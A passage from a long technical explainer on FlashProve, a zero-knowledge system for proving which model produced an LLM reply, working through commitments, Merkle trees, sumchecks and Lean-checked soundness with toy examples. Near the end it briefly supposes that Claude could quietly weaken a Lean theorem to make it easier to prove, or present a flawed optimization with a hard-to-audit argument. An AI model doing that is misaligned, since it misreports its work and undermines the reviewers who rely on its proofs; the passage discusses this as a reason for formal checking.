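The list above still contains the weights. To hide them, the provider can add a random fifth point, say a height of 40 at position 4, and take the curve of degree at most 4 through all five points. It then commits only to the curve's values at positions 5 to 12. The first row below shows those values in the finite field with p = 97. The second shows them after the provider changes the weight 5 to 4 and keeps the random 40.

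| Position | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 3, 5, 4, 2 | 4 | 13 | 31 | 61 | 48 | 73 | 62 | 77 |
| Weights 3, 4, 4, 2 | 9 | 37 | 4 | 27 | 72 | 51 | 16 | 62 |

All eight values must change, because two different curves of degree at most 4 share at most four points, and these two already share four, at the other three weights and the random number.

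Someone who sees only the 4 at position 5 learns nothing about the weights. For any four weights, exactly one random number puts the curve through that value, so every set of weights remains equally possible.

A real model has far too many weights for one curve. In FlashProve-Next, Song arranges the weights in a table, encodes each row separately and hashes whole columns, so opening one position reveals one value from every row.

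### Hashing the list into a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree hashes neighbouring values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value (the root) is left. As a toy hash, write two numbers side by side as four digits and take the remainder after division by 97. The values 4 and 13 become 0413, which leaves 25. The first row of the table gives this tree:

- values: 4, 13, 31, 61, 48, 73, 62, 77
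- first level: 25, 57, 23, 69
- second level: 35, 41
- root: 49

The root in the second row of the table is 52, so changing one weight changed the commitment. In practice, BLAKE2b rules out the collisions that this toy hash allows.

The tree lets the provider reveal one value without sending the whole list. To open position 7, the provider sends 31 together with 61, 25 and 41. The verifier hashes 31 and 61 to get 57, then 25 and 57 to get 35, then 35 and 41 to get 49, which matches the root. A false value would produce a different root unless the provider could find a collision. Checking one value takes three hashes for a list of eight and about thirty for a list of a billion. Patel (2026) proved in *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM* that commitments built only from a hash function cannot do substantially better.

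In the toy tree, opening the 31 also reveals its neighbour, 61. To keep unopened values secret, the prover first hashes each value with a random string, as Ana did with her number. Song uses a 256-bit string for each column.

A root alone does not show that the hashed numbers lie on a curve. Somebody could hash eight arbitrary numbers that don't correspond to any set of weights. The provider therefore publishes one-off proofs about the commitment along with the root, and these proofs make up nearly all of the commitment's few megabytes. Song's version of such a proof checks 206 random columns. If at least 30% of the columns were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be at most 0.7^206, or about 1 in 10^32. If fewer are wrong, the remaining columns still determine a single set of weights.

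### Why the commitment wears out

Each proof opens some positions of the same encoded weights, and anyone who collects proofs can combine what they reveal. In the toy example, one random number hides the weights through one opening, after which all 88,529,281 sets of four weights (97^4) remain possible. A second opening cuts them to 912,673, and a fifth leaves only one. Song proves that, for commitments of this kind, an outsider can recover a row once the number of opened positions reaches the number of weights in the row plus the number of random values. Fresh randomness in each proof would not help, because the verifier has to read values that match the published root, and those values never change.

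The provider can postpone this by mixing in many random values, but it has to stop before the proofs use them up. Solberg puts FlashProve's limit at 688,127 batches at most. At 24 requests per batch, as in Anthropic's main test, that is 16,515,048 requests, in line with Razzaq's figure of about 16 million. Each batch counts equally toward the limit, however many requests it contains, so a provider that proves every request separately, perhaps to send proofs sooner, can prove at most 688,127 requests with the same commitment.

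The strict check of a 100-token reply takes 100 proofs, so even with full batches one commitment covers only about 165,000 such replies. How soon a provider reaches that limit depends mostly on how much hardware it uses for proving. At Razzaq's figure of 221 to 226 seconds per batch of 24, one GPU running continuously would take almost five years to reach the limit, and a hundred GPUs would take less than three weeks.

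Going over the limit risks exposing the provider's secrets, but it doesn't help the provider cheat, since the root still fixes the same weights. Maverick has no secrets to lose because its weights are public. A company with closed weights has to keep count across all its customers, because a rival could pool their proofs. When the provider reaches the limit, it draws new random numbers and repeats the whole step. Pogorelec says the step happens "once per model", which is true only if the provider stays within the limit for that model.

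Other designs, such as Sable and Song, avoid the limit. Sable's root contains no hiding randomness and can be used for any number of proofs, but Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits open models. Song keeps the opened values inside the zero-knowledge proof, so the customer can see which positions the proof checked but not the values there. Its commitment can also be reused indefinitely, but the setup proof took about an hour on a consumer GPU for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

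### Connecting the commitment to a name

Nothing in this procedure involves the name "Maverick", so the link between root and name has to come from somewhere else.

Customers can check an open model's root by downloading the weights, repeating the procedure and comparing roots, but only if the provider also releases the random numbers FlashProve uses to hide the weights. In the toy example, changing the random number from 40 to 41 changes the root from 49 to 19, so a customer who knows only the four weights cannot tell which root to expect. The provider of an open model can safely release the random numbers because the weights they hide are already public, and customers should insist on it. With Sable, anyone can compute the root from the public weights alone.

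The conversion to integers also has to be repeatable. Anthropic's team started from a third party's 4-bit copy of Maverick, so a matching root would show that the provider had committed to that copy. It would not show whether the copy is a fair rounding of Meta's release, which someone could check by rounding Meta's weights again with the same recipe. Few customers will do any of this themselves, because it takes about 39 minutes on the kind of machine that makes the proofs. But one person can publish the result for everyone, and anyone who doubts it can repeat the work.

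If the weights are closed, an evaluator or auditor has to do the check under an agreement with the provider. The auditor needs access to the weights and the random numbers. They compute the root on a machine the provider can't tamper with and sign a statement such as "Root C contains version 2.1 of this model, which we examined in November." Customers then rely on the auditor's honesty and care.

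An evaluator can also link test results to a root without seeing the weights. It sends its test questions through the ordinary API and asks for proofs under C. If the proofs are valid, the scores belong to the model behind C, and a customer who later receives proofs under C knows those scores apply. For many customers, these scores are more useful than a model's name because they care how well the model did on the tests. This method works best when each test answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, because the one-token check then covers the whole answer.

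The easiest option is for the provider to announce on its website that root C is Maverick. A dishonest provider can lie, but every proof it gives still has to fit the same weights, so it can't use Maverick for the requests that look like tests and Gemma 4 for the rest, at least for the tokens that the proofs cover. If an auditor later sees the weights, a false announcement is evidence against the provider. A customer could also put Parikh's forty questions to the endpoint, ask for a proof of each answer's first token, and compare the answers with those of a trusted copy of Maverick. A poor match would be a good reason to doubt the announcement, but a good match would be weaker evidence because a related model might give many of the same answers.

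### Updates and changed commitments

Any change to the weights requires a new commitment, even if the provider only rounds them differently. The provider has to run the whole step again, publish the new root with a version label, and get the link to the name checked again. It should also keep the old commitment available, because customers need it to check old proofs. A new system prompt doesn't require a new FlashProve commitment, since the prompt is part of the window. In Song's design, the commitment also covers hidden prompts, but in a separate part, so the provider can change them without encoding the weights again.

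A provider that has used up its allowance publishes a new root for the same model, and outsiders can't tell this renewal from an update or a swap. A dishonest provider could announce a routine renewal while switching to a cheaper model. To rule this out, the provider could prove in zero knowledge that both roots commit to the same weights, or have the auditor check again. Constantin mentions that regulators could check whether a provider's chips were serving approved models. In practice, they would need to keep a list of approved roots and examine every renewal too.

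A client can notice a changed root only if it has saved the old one. The root is an input to the verifier, and a carelessly written program might take it from the same message as the proof. A router could then send a reply from Gemma 4 with Gemma 4's own root and a valid proof, and the program would accept it. The client should get the root from the provider or auditor through a separate channel, store it, and reject proofs under any other root until somebody has explained the change.

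Storing the root doesn't help a client that received the wrong one at the start. A provider could give most customers one root and a few customers another, and each customer would see a root that never changed. Customers could discover this by comparing roots, most easily through a public log. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes such logs for trusted hardware, which store hardware certificates and code changes so that an auditor can later check what ran on a given day. A log of commitments could list each root with its date, model name, version and the auditor who vouched for it. A client would accept only roots in the log, where everyone could see if the provider added a second root for Maverick.

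## Generating the proof for a request

To make a proof, the provider works from its stored record of the request, which in the running example holds the 900 tokens of the prompt and the 100 tokens of the reply. A one-token check goes roughly like this:

1. The provider runs the integer model over the 900 prompt tokens and compares its top choice with the first token of the reply.
2. During the run it records the intermediate values. This record is the trace.
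3. It encodes the trace and hashes it into a Merkle root, as it did earlier with the weights.
4. It hashes the roots and the public inputs to get unpredictable numbers, called challenges. It answers each challenge with a few numbers computed from the trace and the weights, then hashes those answers to get the next challenge.
5. The last challenges select positions in the encoded lists. The provider opens these positions and adds the hashes that connect them to the roots.
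6. It puts the roots, answers, opened values and hashes into one file, which is the proof.

Sun reports that the trace includes matrix products, rounding steps and non-linear functions. For the toy model with a = 2 and b = 1, the trace would hold the inputs 2 and 1 and the scores 11 and 10. Because the trace records the results, the proof can check each operation separately, and checking a result often takes much less work than computing it.

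### Interactive oracle proofs

Solberg describes FlashProve as a compiled interactive oracle proof. In an interactive proof, the verifier makes random choices and the prover responds, as Ben and Ana do in the game with the coloured balls. In an interactive oracle proof, some of the prover's messages are lists, called oracles, that are too long for the verifier to read in full. The verifier can look up any entry but reads only a few, and the prover cannot change a list after handing it over.

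This game is idealized, because nobody can hand over hundreds of billions of numbers and have the other side read only a hundred. Compiling it produces a real proof that works the same way, with Merkle roots replacing the long lists and a hash function replacing the verifier's random choices. Razzaq notes that Starknet, a network that processes cryptocurrency transactions in bulk and proves the results, uses proofs from the same family.

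### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

A classic check, published by Rūsiņš Freivalds in the 1970s, illustrates how a proof can test a matrix product without repeating it. (FlashProve's own check has to be more elaborate, since this one needs all the numbers in the open.) The toy model's weights form a 2-by-2 matrix, with 3 and 5 in the row for "yes" and 4 and 2 in the row for "no". Suppose the model processes two positions in a text:

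| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 3 |
| "yes" score, 3 × a + 5 × b | 11 | 18 |
| "no" score, 4 × a + 2 × b | 10 | 10 |

The provider fixes the four scores. The verifier then draws two random numbers from 0 to 96, say 2 and 3, and adds 2 times the first column to 3 times the second. The mixed inputs are a = 7 and b = 11, and the mixed scores are 76 for "yes" and 50 for "no". If the scores are right, the weights must turn the mixed inputs into the mixed scores. They do, because 3 × 7 + 5 × 11 = 76 and 4 × 7 + 2 × 11 = 50.

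Now suppose the provider claims that "no" scored 12 at position 1, so that it beats "yes". The mixed score for "no" becomes 2 × 12 + 3 × 10 = 54, but the weights still give 50, so the check fails. In the field with p = 97, this false claim passes only if the first random number is 0, which has a 1 in 97 chance. No wrong product has a better chance of passing, because if a row contains an error, then for any value of one random number, at most one value of the other makes the errors cancel.

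With the Goldilocks prime, the chance drops to about 1 in 18 quintillion, or 2^−64. That still falls short of FlashProve's target of 128-bit security, under which an attack should take about 2^128 steps. Song and Solberg both close this gap as proof systems commonly do, by drawing challenges from a larger field in which each element consists of several ordinary ones.

The check isn't worth doing for matrices this small, because it takes 12 multiplications and computing the product takes only 8. For two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices, computing the product the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications, while the check takes 75 million.

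### Why the challenge must come last

A provider that knew the random numbers in advance could cheat easily. If they were 2 and 3, it could claim that "no" scored 13 and 8 instead of 10 and 10. The mixed score would still be 2 × 13 + 3 × 8 = 50, and "no" would win at position 1. The provider therefore has to fix the scores before anyone knows the random numbers.

In a live exchange, the verifier waits for the provider's commitment before drawing the random numbers for its challenge. The Fiat–Shamir method enforces the same order without a live verifier. The provider hashes everything it has committed to so far and uses the hash as the challenge. If it then changes the scores to 13 and 8, the Merkle root changes, and so does the challenge. The errors that cancelled under the old challenge will almost certainly not cancel under the new one.

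The hash also has to cover the public inputs: the architecture, the window, the claimed token and the commitment to the weights. If it left out the token, for example, a provider could see the challenges and then search for a token that happened to satisfy them.

This method gives a dishonest provider one advantage, the ability to retry in private. Ben would notice if Ana kept restarting the ball game, but a provider can change a random string in the trace commitment, get a new challenge, and discard every failed attempt without anyone seeing. In the toy field, a false product would pass after about 97 attempts on average.

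Song allows for 2^64 cheating attempts over the lifetime of FlashProve-Next and wants the total chance of a successful cheat to stay below 2^−40, so each attempt can succeed with a chance of at most about 2^−104. Solberg also makes retries require more computation. Sable's prover has to solve a hash puzzle, which takes about a billion tries, before it can determine which positions it must open. An honest prover does this once per proof, but a cheating prover has to do it again on each attempt that gets that far.

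### Sumchecks

The random-vector check requires the full matrices, which a FlashProve customer doesn't have. The weights are secret, and the inputs and scores are both secret and too long to send. The sumcheck protocol avoids this problem by reducing a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single point. FlashProve runs about 2,000 sumchecks for one inference, according to the Chinese news article *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026). Many of them probably check matrix products, a standard use of the method. Solberg mentions that zkLLM, an earlier system for language models, handles such operations with sumchecks.

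In the example, the verifier also mixes the two rows, taking 1 times "yes" plus 2 times "no". The mixed score is 76 + 2 × 50 = 176. The mixed weights are 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 for a and 5 + 2 × 2 = 9 for b. The provider has to show that 11 × 7 + 9 × 11 = 176 to a verifier that sees only the 176.

The provider draws a line through each pair of numbers. The weights 11 and 9 lie on the line 11 − 2k, at k = 0 and k = 1. The inputs 7 and 11 lie on 7 + 4k. The provider multiplies the two expressions and sends the result, 77 + 30k − 8k², to the verifier. The verifier puts in k = 0 and k = 1, gets 77 and 99, and confirms that they add up to 176.

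So far this shows only that the formula fits the claimed sum. The verifier then picks a random k, say 5, where the formula gives 77 + 150 − 200 = 27. At k = 5 the two lines have the values 1 and 27, and their product is also 27. If the claimed sum were false, the provider would have to send a false formula. Two different quadratic formulas agree for at most two values of k, so the false one would have at most a 2 in 97 chance of passing this check.

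Longer lists take more rounds, each of which halves the list. A sum of 4,096 products needs 12 rounds, with a few numbers per round. At the end, the verifier needs just one value that depends on the weights and one that depends on the inputs, which are 1 and 27 in this example. Each value is a weighted sum of committed numbers, and the provider must still prove that it computed both sums correctly.

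### Table lookups

A matrix check can't verify the exponential function or other steps that the integer model computes with lookup tables. Scanning the table once for every lookup would take far too long.

LogUp, the method Sable uses, checks all lookups together. A random challenge first merges each input and output into one number. Say the four rows of a table become 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the trace used the first row once and the third row twice. The provider commits to these counts. The verifier then picks another random number, say 5, and compares two sums:

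- over the lookups: 1/(5 − 1) + 1/(5 − 3) + 1/(5 − 3) = 5/4
- over the table: 1/(5 − 1) + 2/(5 − 3) = 5/4

If a lookup had used a pair that merged into 6, which is not in the table, the first sum would contain 1/(5 − 6), and the second sum, with its counts fixed in advance, would almost certainly not match it. Both sums can go through a sumcheck, so the customer doesn't have to add up billions of fractions.

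In a field with prime p, adding a number to itself p times gives zero, so a provider could make a false lookup cancel out of the sum by repeating it exactly p times. Sable's prime is only about 2.1 billion, and running one 16,384-token sequence through a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 700 billion lookups, so Solberg splits them into groups of at most about a billion. A prover that used LogUp with the Goldilocks prime would not need to split them, because that prime is about 18 quintillion, far more than the number of lookups in one proof.

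### Checking the choice of expert

In Maverick's mixture-of-experts layers, a small component called the router scores 128 blocks of weights, called experts, for each token and picks the highest-scoring one. If a proof checked only the experts' calculations, a provider could send tokens to the wrong experts, which could change the answer even though every matrix product was correct.

FlashProve therefore checks the router too. The router computes its scores with a matrix product, which the proof can check like any other matrix product. A prover can show that the chosen score is the highest by recording how far it is above each of the other scores and proving that no difference is negative.

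Suppose four experts score 14, 9, 20 and 17. The third wins, and subtracting each score from 20 gives differences of 6, 11, 0 and 3. If the provider claims that the first expert won, two of the differences are −6 and −3, which appear as 91 and 94 in the field with p = 97. Both break the rule that differences must lie between 0 and 48. The same kind of check can compare the final token with all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in Maverick's vocabulary.

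The expert's number stays in the hidden part of the trace to protect the provider. Routing depends on the weights, so a customer who saw which experts ran for many prompts of their choosing could learn a good deal about how the router assigns work. The proof must also look the same whichever experts ran. If it opened positions only in the weights of the experts it had used, for example, those positions would reveal the routing.

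Zero knowledge covers the contents of the proof file but not the time taken to generate it. If a provider's hardware takes longer when many tokens go to the same expert, a customer could learn something about the routing from the delay. Song requires that neither the size nor the arrival time of a proof depend on secrets. A FlashProve provider could get much the same protection by releasing its proofs at fixed times.

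### Proximity tests

The sumchecks end with claims about weighted sums of the committed numbers. These claims are meaningful only if the committed lists are Reed–Solomon encodings. A proximity test checks that each list is close to such an encoding, meaning that it agrees with a low-degree curve at all but a limited share of positions. A test that opens a hundred positions can't rule out one wrong entry among billions, but as with the weights, a few wrong entries do no harm.

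FRI, a widely used proximity test, works by folding. Take the curve 3 + 5x + 4x² + 2x³. Its even powers have the coefficients 3 and 4, and its odd powers have 5 and 2. With a random challenge of 2, the prover adds twice the odd coefficients to the even ones:

- 3 + 2 × 5 = 13
- 4 + 2 × 2 = 8

This gives a simpler curve, 13 + 8x, and the prover commits to its values. With a challenge of 3, the next fold gives the constant 13 + 3 × 8 = 37, which the prover sends openly.

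The verifier checks the folds at random places. For example, the first curve has the value 14 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1. Half their sum and half their difference are both 7, so the folded curve should have the value 7 + 2 × 7 = 21 at x = 1, which matches 13 + 8. If the original list is far from every curve of low degree, the prover can reach a constant only by breaking the folding rule at many positions, and the verifier's random checks will very probably hit one of them.

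Chiesa and Fenzi, who co-wrote FlashProve, also co-wrote WHIR, a newer test that needs fewer openings. Sable uses another variant, BaseFold, which runs a sumcheck while folding the list. This both tests the encoding and proves the claimed weighted sum.

An ordinary proximity test leaks information because the numbers it reveals, like 13, 8 and 37, are mixtures of secret values. In a zero-knowledge test, the prover first commits to a mask, a second curve with random coefficients such as 60, 12, 88 and 41. The verifier then picks a multiplier, say 2, and the test runs on the mask plus twice the original curve. The combined coefficients are 66, 22, 96 and 45. Any four coefficients would have been equally likely, so folding them reveals nothing about the original. The test still works because, if the original list is far from every low-degree curve, the combined list will be too for nearly every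 multiplier.

The numbers sent during sumchecks also need masks, because they can reveal something about the weights, as the formula 77 + 30k − 8k² does in the example above. Sable has no masks. FlashProve's test is zero-knowledge, and the random numbers mixed into the weights mask the values at the positions the test opens, up to the commitment's limit.

### Proving 400 billion parameters on one GPU

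Razzaq attributes FlashProve's speed to three engineering choices. The first is to record calculations only for the experts that ran. By Solberg's count, a token passes through only 16.15 billion of Maverick's 400.7 billion weights (孙 and Razzaq put it at about 17 billion), so the trace is about 4% as large as it would be if every token went through every expert. A dense model, in which every token uses all the weights, would get no such saving, so Maverick is a favourable test case for its size.

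The provider has fewer calculations to prove, but it still has to load nearly all the model's weights for each window. With 1,024 tokens spread evenly over 128 experts, each expert in a layer gets about eight tokens, and the chance that a particular expert gets none is about 1 in 3,000.

That makes the second choice, proving requests in batches, more valuable. In a full batch of 24 windows, each expert processes about 192 tokens each time the GPU loads it. FlashProve accepts up to 64 requests per batch, and the GPU works on parts of several proofs at once. 孙 reports that the batch also shares one set of queries to the weight commitment, so the commitment wears out with each batch rather than each request. In Anthropic's test, batching cut the time per proof from about 58 seconds to 9.

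Proving a reply after it has been written makes batching easy. A model writes a reply one token at a time, but it can process a prompt much faster because it already has all the tokens and can work on them in parallel. It can process a stored reply in the same way. The provider can also collect requests until it has a full batch, which it couldn't do while customers were waiting for an answer to begin. The drawback is that a customer may act on a false reply before any proof arrives.

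The third choice is to keep the weights in the computer's main memory and load them onto the GPU one segment at a time, because the 4-bit weights take up about 232 GB and the GPU has 80 GB. The system needs about 290 GB of main memory. The GPU does the calculations and the encoding for each segment, then frees the space for the next. It has to encode the weights again because the encoded version is larger than the weights themselves and there is nowhere to keep it. The provider saves only a 2.15 GB file from the offline phase.

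Fiat–Shamir complicates streaming because the challenges depend on the commitment to the whole trace. The prover can't answer challenges about the first layer until it has processed the last, and by then it may have had to discard the first layer's values. Solberg puts the trace for the 16,384-token sequence at about 600 billion numbers, which would fill 2.4 TB at four bytes each. Sable's prover therefore goes through the model twice. The first pass commits to the trace, and the second recomputes each layer's values and answers the challenges, working back from the output to the input. FlashProve also splits its trace into segments.

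### When the provider cannot produce a proof

An overlong window is the easiest failure to spot, because the provider only has to count tokens. A 950-token prompt and a 100-token reply make 1,050 tokens, 26 too many for a whole-reply check. The provider can still offer that check for the first 74 tokens of the reply, or one-token checks for any of the first 75. It should not cut the beginning off the prompt to make room, because the resulting proof, even if valid, would be for a prompt the customer never sent.

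A mismatched token shows up after the integer run, before the compute-heavy part begins. In an example from Anthropic, which 孙 reproduces, the floating-point model says to boil something for 7 minutes and the integer model chooses 8. The provider cannot prove the "7" because one of the recorded differences between scores would be negative, and no honest run of the prover can turn that into a valid proof. The provider could prove the "8" instead, so the customer's program must compare the token in the proof with the one in the reply.

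The provider then has to find out why the tokens differ. It can start with its own records:

- If the service samples at random, the stored token may simply not have been the top choice.
- If the record lacks a system prompt or a formatting marker, the integer model has read a different text from the one the serving model read.
- If the ordinary floating-point model chooses "7" again on the same window, and the integer scores for "7" and "8" are close, the different arithmetic is the likely cause.
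- If neither model ranks the stored token anywhere near the top, somebody may have tampered with the reply, and the provider should investigate its server.

A provider that checks all the tokens before forming a batch can set the mismatches aside and use GPU time only on requests it can prove.

Other failures come from the equipment. The software allows batches of 64 requests, but Razzaq notes that FlashProve's performance guide describes them as unreliable on 80 GB cards. A provider that runs out of memory should therefore try a smaller batch. A hardware error during proving could also corrupt a value, causing the verifier to reject the proof. Running the verifier on each proof before sending it would catch this, though it takes some processor time.

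All these failures can look like fraud to the customer, because no valid proof arrives. The provider can freely explain that a window was too long, but explaining a mismatch is riskier because the proof is supposed to hide the integer model's scores. Song's design has the provider publish its refusal rules and deadlines in advance and keep a public log of outages. A FlashProve provider could do the same, though this would not reduce the number of mismatches.

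## Verifying the proof and deciding whom to trust

The customer checks a proof with a program called the verifier. The verifier doesn't run the model or have access to the weights, and its answer is only as reliable as the inputs the customer gives it.

### Running the check

To check the 100-token reply to the 900-token prompt, the customer goes through these steps:

1. Get the root of the commitment from a source the router doesn't control, such as a public log, and store it.
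2. Get the architecture, including the rounding rules and lookup tables, from an equally reliable source.
3. Download the one-off proofs about the commitment and check them. 孙 lists an offline proof and a linking proof.
4. Convert the prompt and the reply into tokens with the model's published tokenizer, and put them in one window with the usual formatting markers.
5. Choose the one-token check or the whole-reply check, and set that choice in the verifier.
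6. Run the verifier on these inputs and the provider's proof file.
7. Save the result together with the inputs and the verifier's version number.

Proofs can come from any source, even a router the customer distrusts, because the verifier rejects bad ones. The other inputs need more care because the verifier does not check them. With a = 2 and b = 1, the toy model scores "yes" at 11 and "no" at 10. If a provider could supply an architecture that adds 2 to every "no" score, it could prove that "no" comes next without changing any weights. And if the customer's program took the policy from the proof file, the provider could prove only one token when the customer had asked for a check of the whole reply.

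The verifier repeats the provider's hashing to compute the challenges. It then checks that the provider's answers fit together (in the sumcheck example, that 77 and 99 add up to the claimed 176) and that the opened values lead to the right Merkle roots. It accepts the proof only if every check passes.

The proof arrives after the reply, so the customer has to decide whether to act on the reply before then. Someone who asked for a dinner recipe can start cooking, but a coding agent should wait for the proof before it deletes files or sends data. 孙 points out that nobody can take back information that a tampered reply has already leaked.

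### What acceptance, rejection and a missing proof mean

If the verifier accepts the proof, the customer can conclude that the statement is true, provided the cryptography is secure and the verifier has no serious bug. Anyone with the same files can repeat the check, so the customer can also use the proof to convince a court or a regulator.

A rejection means only that this file doesn't prove this statement. The statement may still be true, because changing a single bit of a valid proof can spoil it. Harmless causes include a broken download, an extra space that changes the tokens, and a root that the provider has since renewed. The customer should rule these out and ask for a new proof. If the verifier rejects the new proof too, either the provider is at fault or somebody has altered the reply or the proof in transit.

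A rejected proof file is poor evidence in a dispute because the customer could have damaged it. An ordinary digital signature helps, although it can't show that the provider is telling the truth. If the provider signs every reply and proof file, a signed file that the verifier rejects shows that the provider sent a bad proof.

A missing proof is the hardest result to interpret. The provider may have cheated, the window may have been too long, the integer model may have ranked another token higher, or the router may have dropped the file. A missing proof means more if the contract sets a deadline and a permitted failure rate, but the customer should still ask the provider directly for the missing files before blaming it, to rule out a fault in the router.

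### The C++ verifier and the Lean verifier

FlashProve comes with a fast verifier written in C++ for everyday use and a slow reference verifier written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. According to Pogorelec, a proof in Lean shows that the reference verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem, and the two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof.

The value of that agreement depends on the test proofs. Suppose the C++ verifier did not check the size of q in the earlier division example, where 18 divided by 4 should round to 5. Both it and the Lean verifier would still accept every honest proof. They would disagree only on a proof from a prover altered to supply q = 29. Good tests therefore need dishonest provers as well as honest ones. FlashProve-Next passed all 14 cheating tests that Song ran on it.

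A customer can also run both programs on the same proof. If only the C++ verifier accepts, the customer should treat the statement as unproven and report a bug. If only the Lean verifier accepts, its answer is the better evidence because that verifier is backed by a theorem. The Lean verifier is slower, but it is worth using when a lot of money or a regulator's decision depends on one proof.

### What Anthropic's team proved in Lean

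People use Lean to write mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs as computer code. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every proof the same way, regardless of who wrote it. Each step must follow from the definitions, from earlier theorems or from axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof.

Anthropic's team used Lean to state and prove that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Such theorems need more precise definitions than those in the introduction. Succinct, a company that develops proof systems, has published Lean proofs for a related hash-based system, and its definitions are a good guide to the general form. Zero knowledge, for instance, means that a procedure called a simulator can produce a realistic record of the exchange without knowing the secret.

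The ball game shows why a simulator matters. Ben knows each time whether he swapped the balls, so he could write a perfect record of a game by himself, including all of Ana's right answers. He can't learn which ball is red from a record of a real game, because he could have written the same record without her.

The soundness definition has to specify what a cheating prover knows at each point. Succinct's version represents the prover as a set of functions whose only inputs are the challenges it has already seen. A mistake here could make the theorem useless. For example, if the Lean definition required the prover to fix its scores before the challenge, but the real program let it choose them afterwards, the theorem would be true and a cheating prover could still get false scores accepted.

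### The error bound and the assumptions

A soundness theorem must also include a numerical bound on the chance that a forgery succeeds. FlashProve's 128-bit target is only a design goal, so anyone who relies on FlashProve should check the Lean theorem for the bound and its conditions.

Those conditions can make a large difference. For Sable, Solberg gives an error of 2^−103 for the interactive version of the proof. That figure includes 30 bits from the hash puzzle the prover must solve. It also relies on the random-oracle model, the assumption that the hash function behaves like a perfectly random function. No theorem can establish this for a real hash function such as BLAKE2b, which is a fixed, public program. People trust BLAKE2b because years of attempts to break it have failed.

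Solberg also uses only proven bounds for the proximity test. Some other proof systems rely on conjectures about these tests, which lets them open fewer positions and send smaller proofs. A reader of FlashProve's theorem should check whether it proves its proximity bound or assumes it.

Assumptions can also enter a Lean proof as axioms. The Ethereum Foundation examined the Lean proofs for SP1, another proof system, and listed four explicit axioms. It warns that a theorem is only as trustworthy as the axioms it depends on, because one can prove anything from a false axiom.

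Hash functions such as BLAKE2b have far more possible inputs than outputs, so some inputs must share a hash, although nobody has found such a collision for BLAKE2b. An axiom saying that no two inputs have the same hash is therefore false, but it is an easy mistake to make. With that axiom, Lean would accept a proof that FlashProve is sound, and also a proof that 1 equals 2. A careful theorem instead puts a bound on the chance that an attacker finds a collision.

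### The paper, the Lean protocol and the running code

Because the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match, the theorems apply directly only to the Lean version.

A mismatch between the paper and the Lean version can be hard to spot. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Nobody could have proved that false statement, so the more dangerous mistake is a statement that is true but weaker than the reader thinks.

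This happened with some of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI published in October 2026. About 290 of their theorems came with Lean code, and Xena found that the code for around 38 of those didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

Readers of FlashProve can check whether its soundness theorem is about the integer model or only about equations in the finite field. A theorem about field equations alone would still be true in the earlier example, where the score for "yes" wraps around and "no" wins, but the customer would get a proof of the wrong token. With such a theorem, someone has to show separately that the numbers never wrap around, as Solberg does for Sable.

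A mismatch between the Lean version and the C++ verifier would be more serious, because most customers will run the C++ verifier. Suppose the Lean protocol hashes the claimed token when it computes the challenges, but a programmer leaves the token out of the C++ version. The C++ verifier would still accept honest proofs from a prover with the same omission, but it might also accept forged proofs.

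Additional formal proofs can close this gap. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) did this for the software library behind the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof connecting the security of Signal's protocol to the library's unmodified machine code. People have to trust only about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions, equal to 0.4% of the proof's length. The same approach could connect FlashProve's C++ verifier to its Lean protocol. Until then, the connection depends on testing and on people reading the code.

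### Claude's role, and what people still have to read

Claude helped build FlashProve and make its proofs faster. Constantin reports that Claude's choices can be hard to audit, and that the team therefore wrote the key security guarantees as Lean proofs. An AI model can produce an optimization and a long argument that it is safe, and a human reviewer may miss a faulty step. Lean's kernel checks every step, so the reviewer doesn't have to follow the argument.

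Rahul Dalal, one of FlashProve's developers, had tried this on a smaller scale with VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to existing proof systems. VEIL relied on thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments that nobody had peer-reviewed. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Dalal used Claude to write the main theorems and their proofs in Lean. He considered the result strong evidence that the theorems followed from their assumptions, but not a substitute for thorough peer review.

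Lean can't check whether the definitions and theorems mean what people think they mean. If Claude wrote those too, it might have made the theorem easier to prove by changing it slightly. *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) collects examples of AI systems mistranslating mathematics into Lean. It shows, for instance, that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the written proof. That kind of mismatch would do no harm in FlashProve, because customers only need the theorem to be true, but they would have a problem if the Lean version stated a different theorem or described a different protocol.

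A human reviewer therefore has several things to do:

- Read the three theorems and every definition they use, and compare them with the paper. The code repository includes an interactive visualizer for this.
- List the axioms and search for the word "sorry", which Lean programmers use as a placeholder for a missing proof.
- Compile the code on a machine they control. For Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena describes needing 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. AI-written code should run in a sandbox, since it could in theory delete files.
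- Compare the C++ verifier with the Lean verifier, check by check.

Lean itself can have bugs, including one in its kernel that affected soundness in 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 appeared to accept because of a different bug, in a text-handling function outside the kernel. Lean's developers fixed it in the next version. Bugs outside the kernel matter for FlashProve because people run the Lean verifier as a program. Its theorem describes what the program should do according to its definitions, but a faulty function underneath could make it do something else. Reviewers should repeat the check whenever a new version of Lean fixes such a bug.

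### What a bug in the prover can damage

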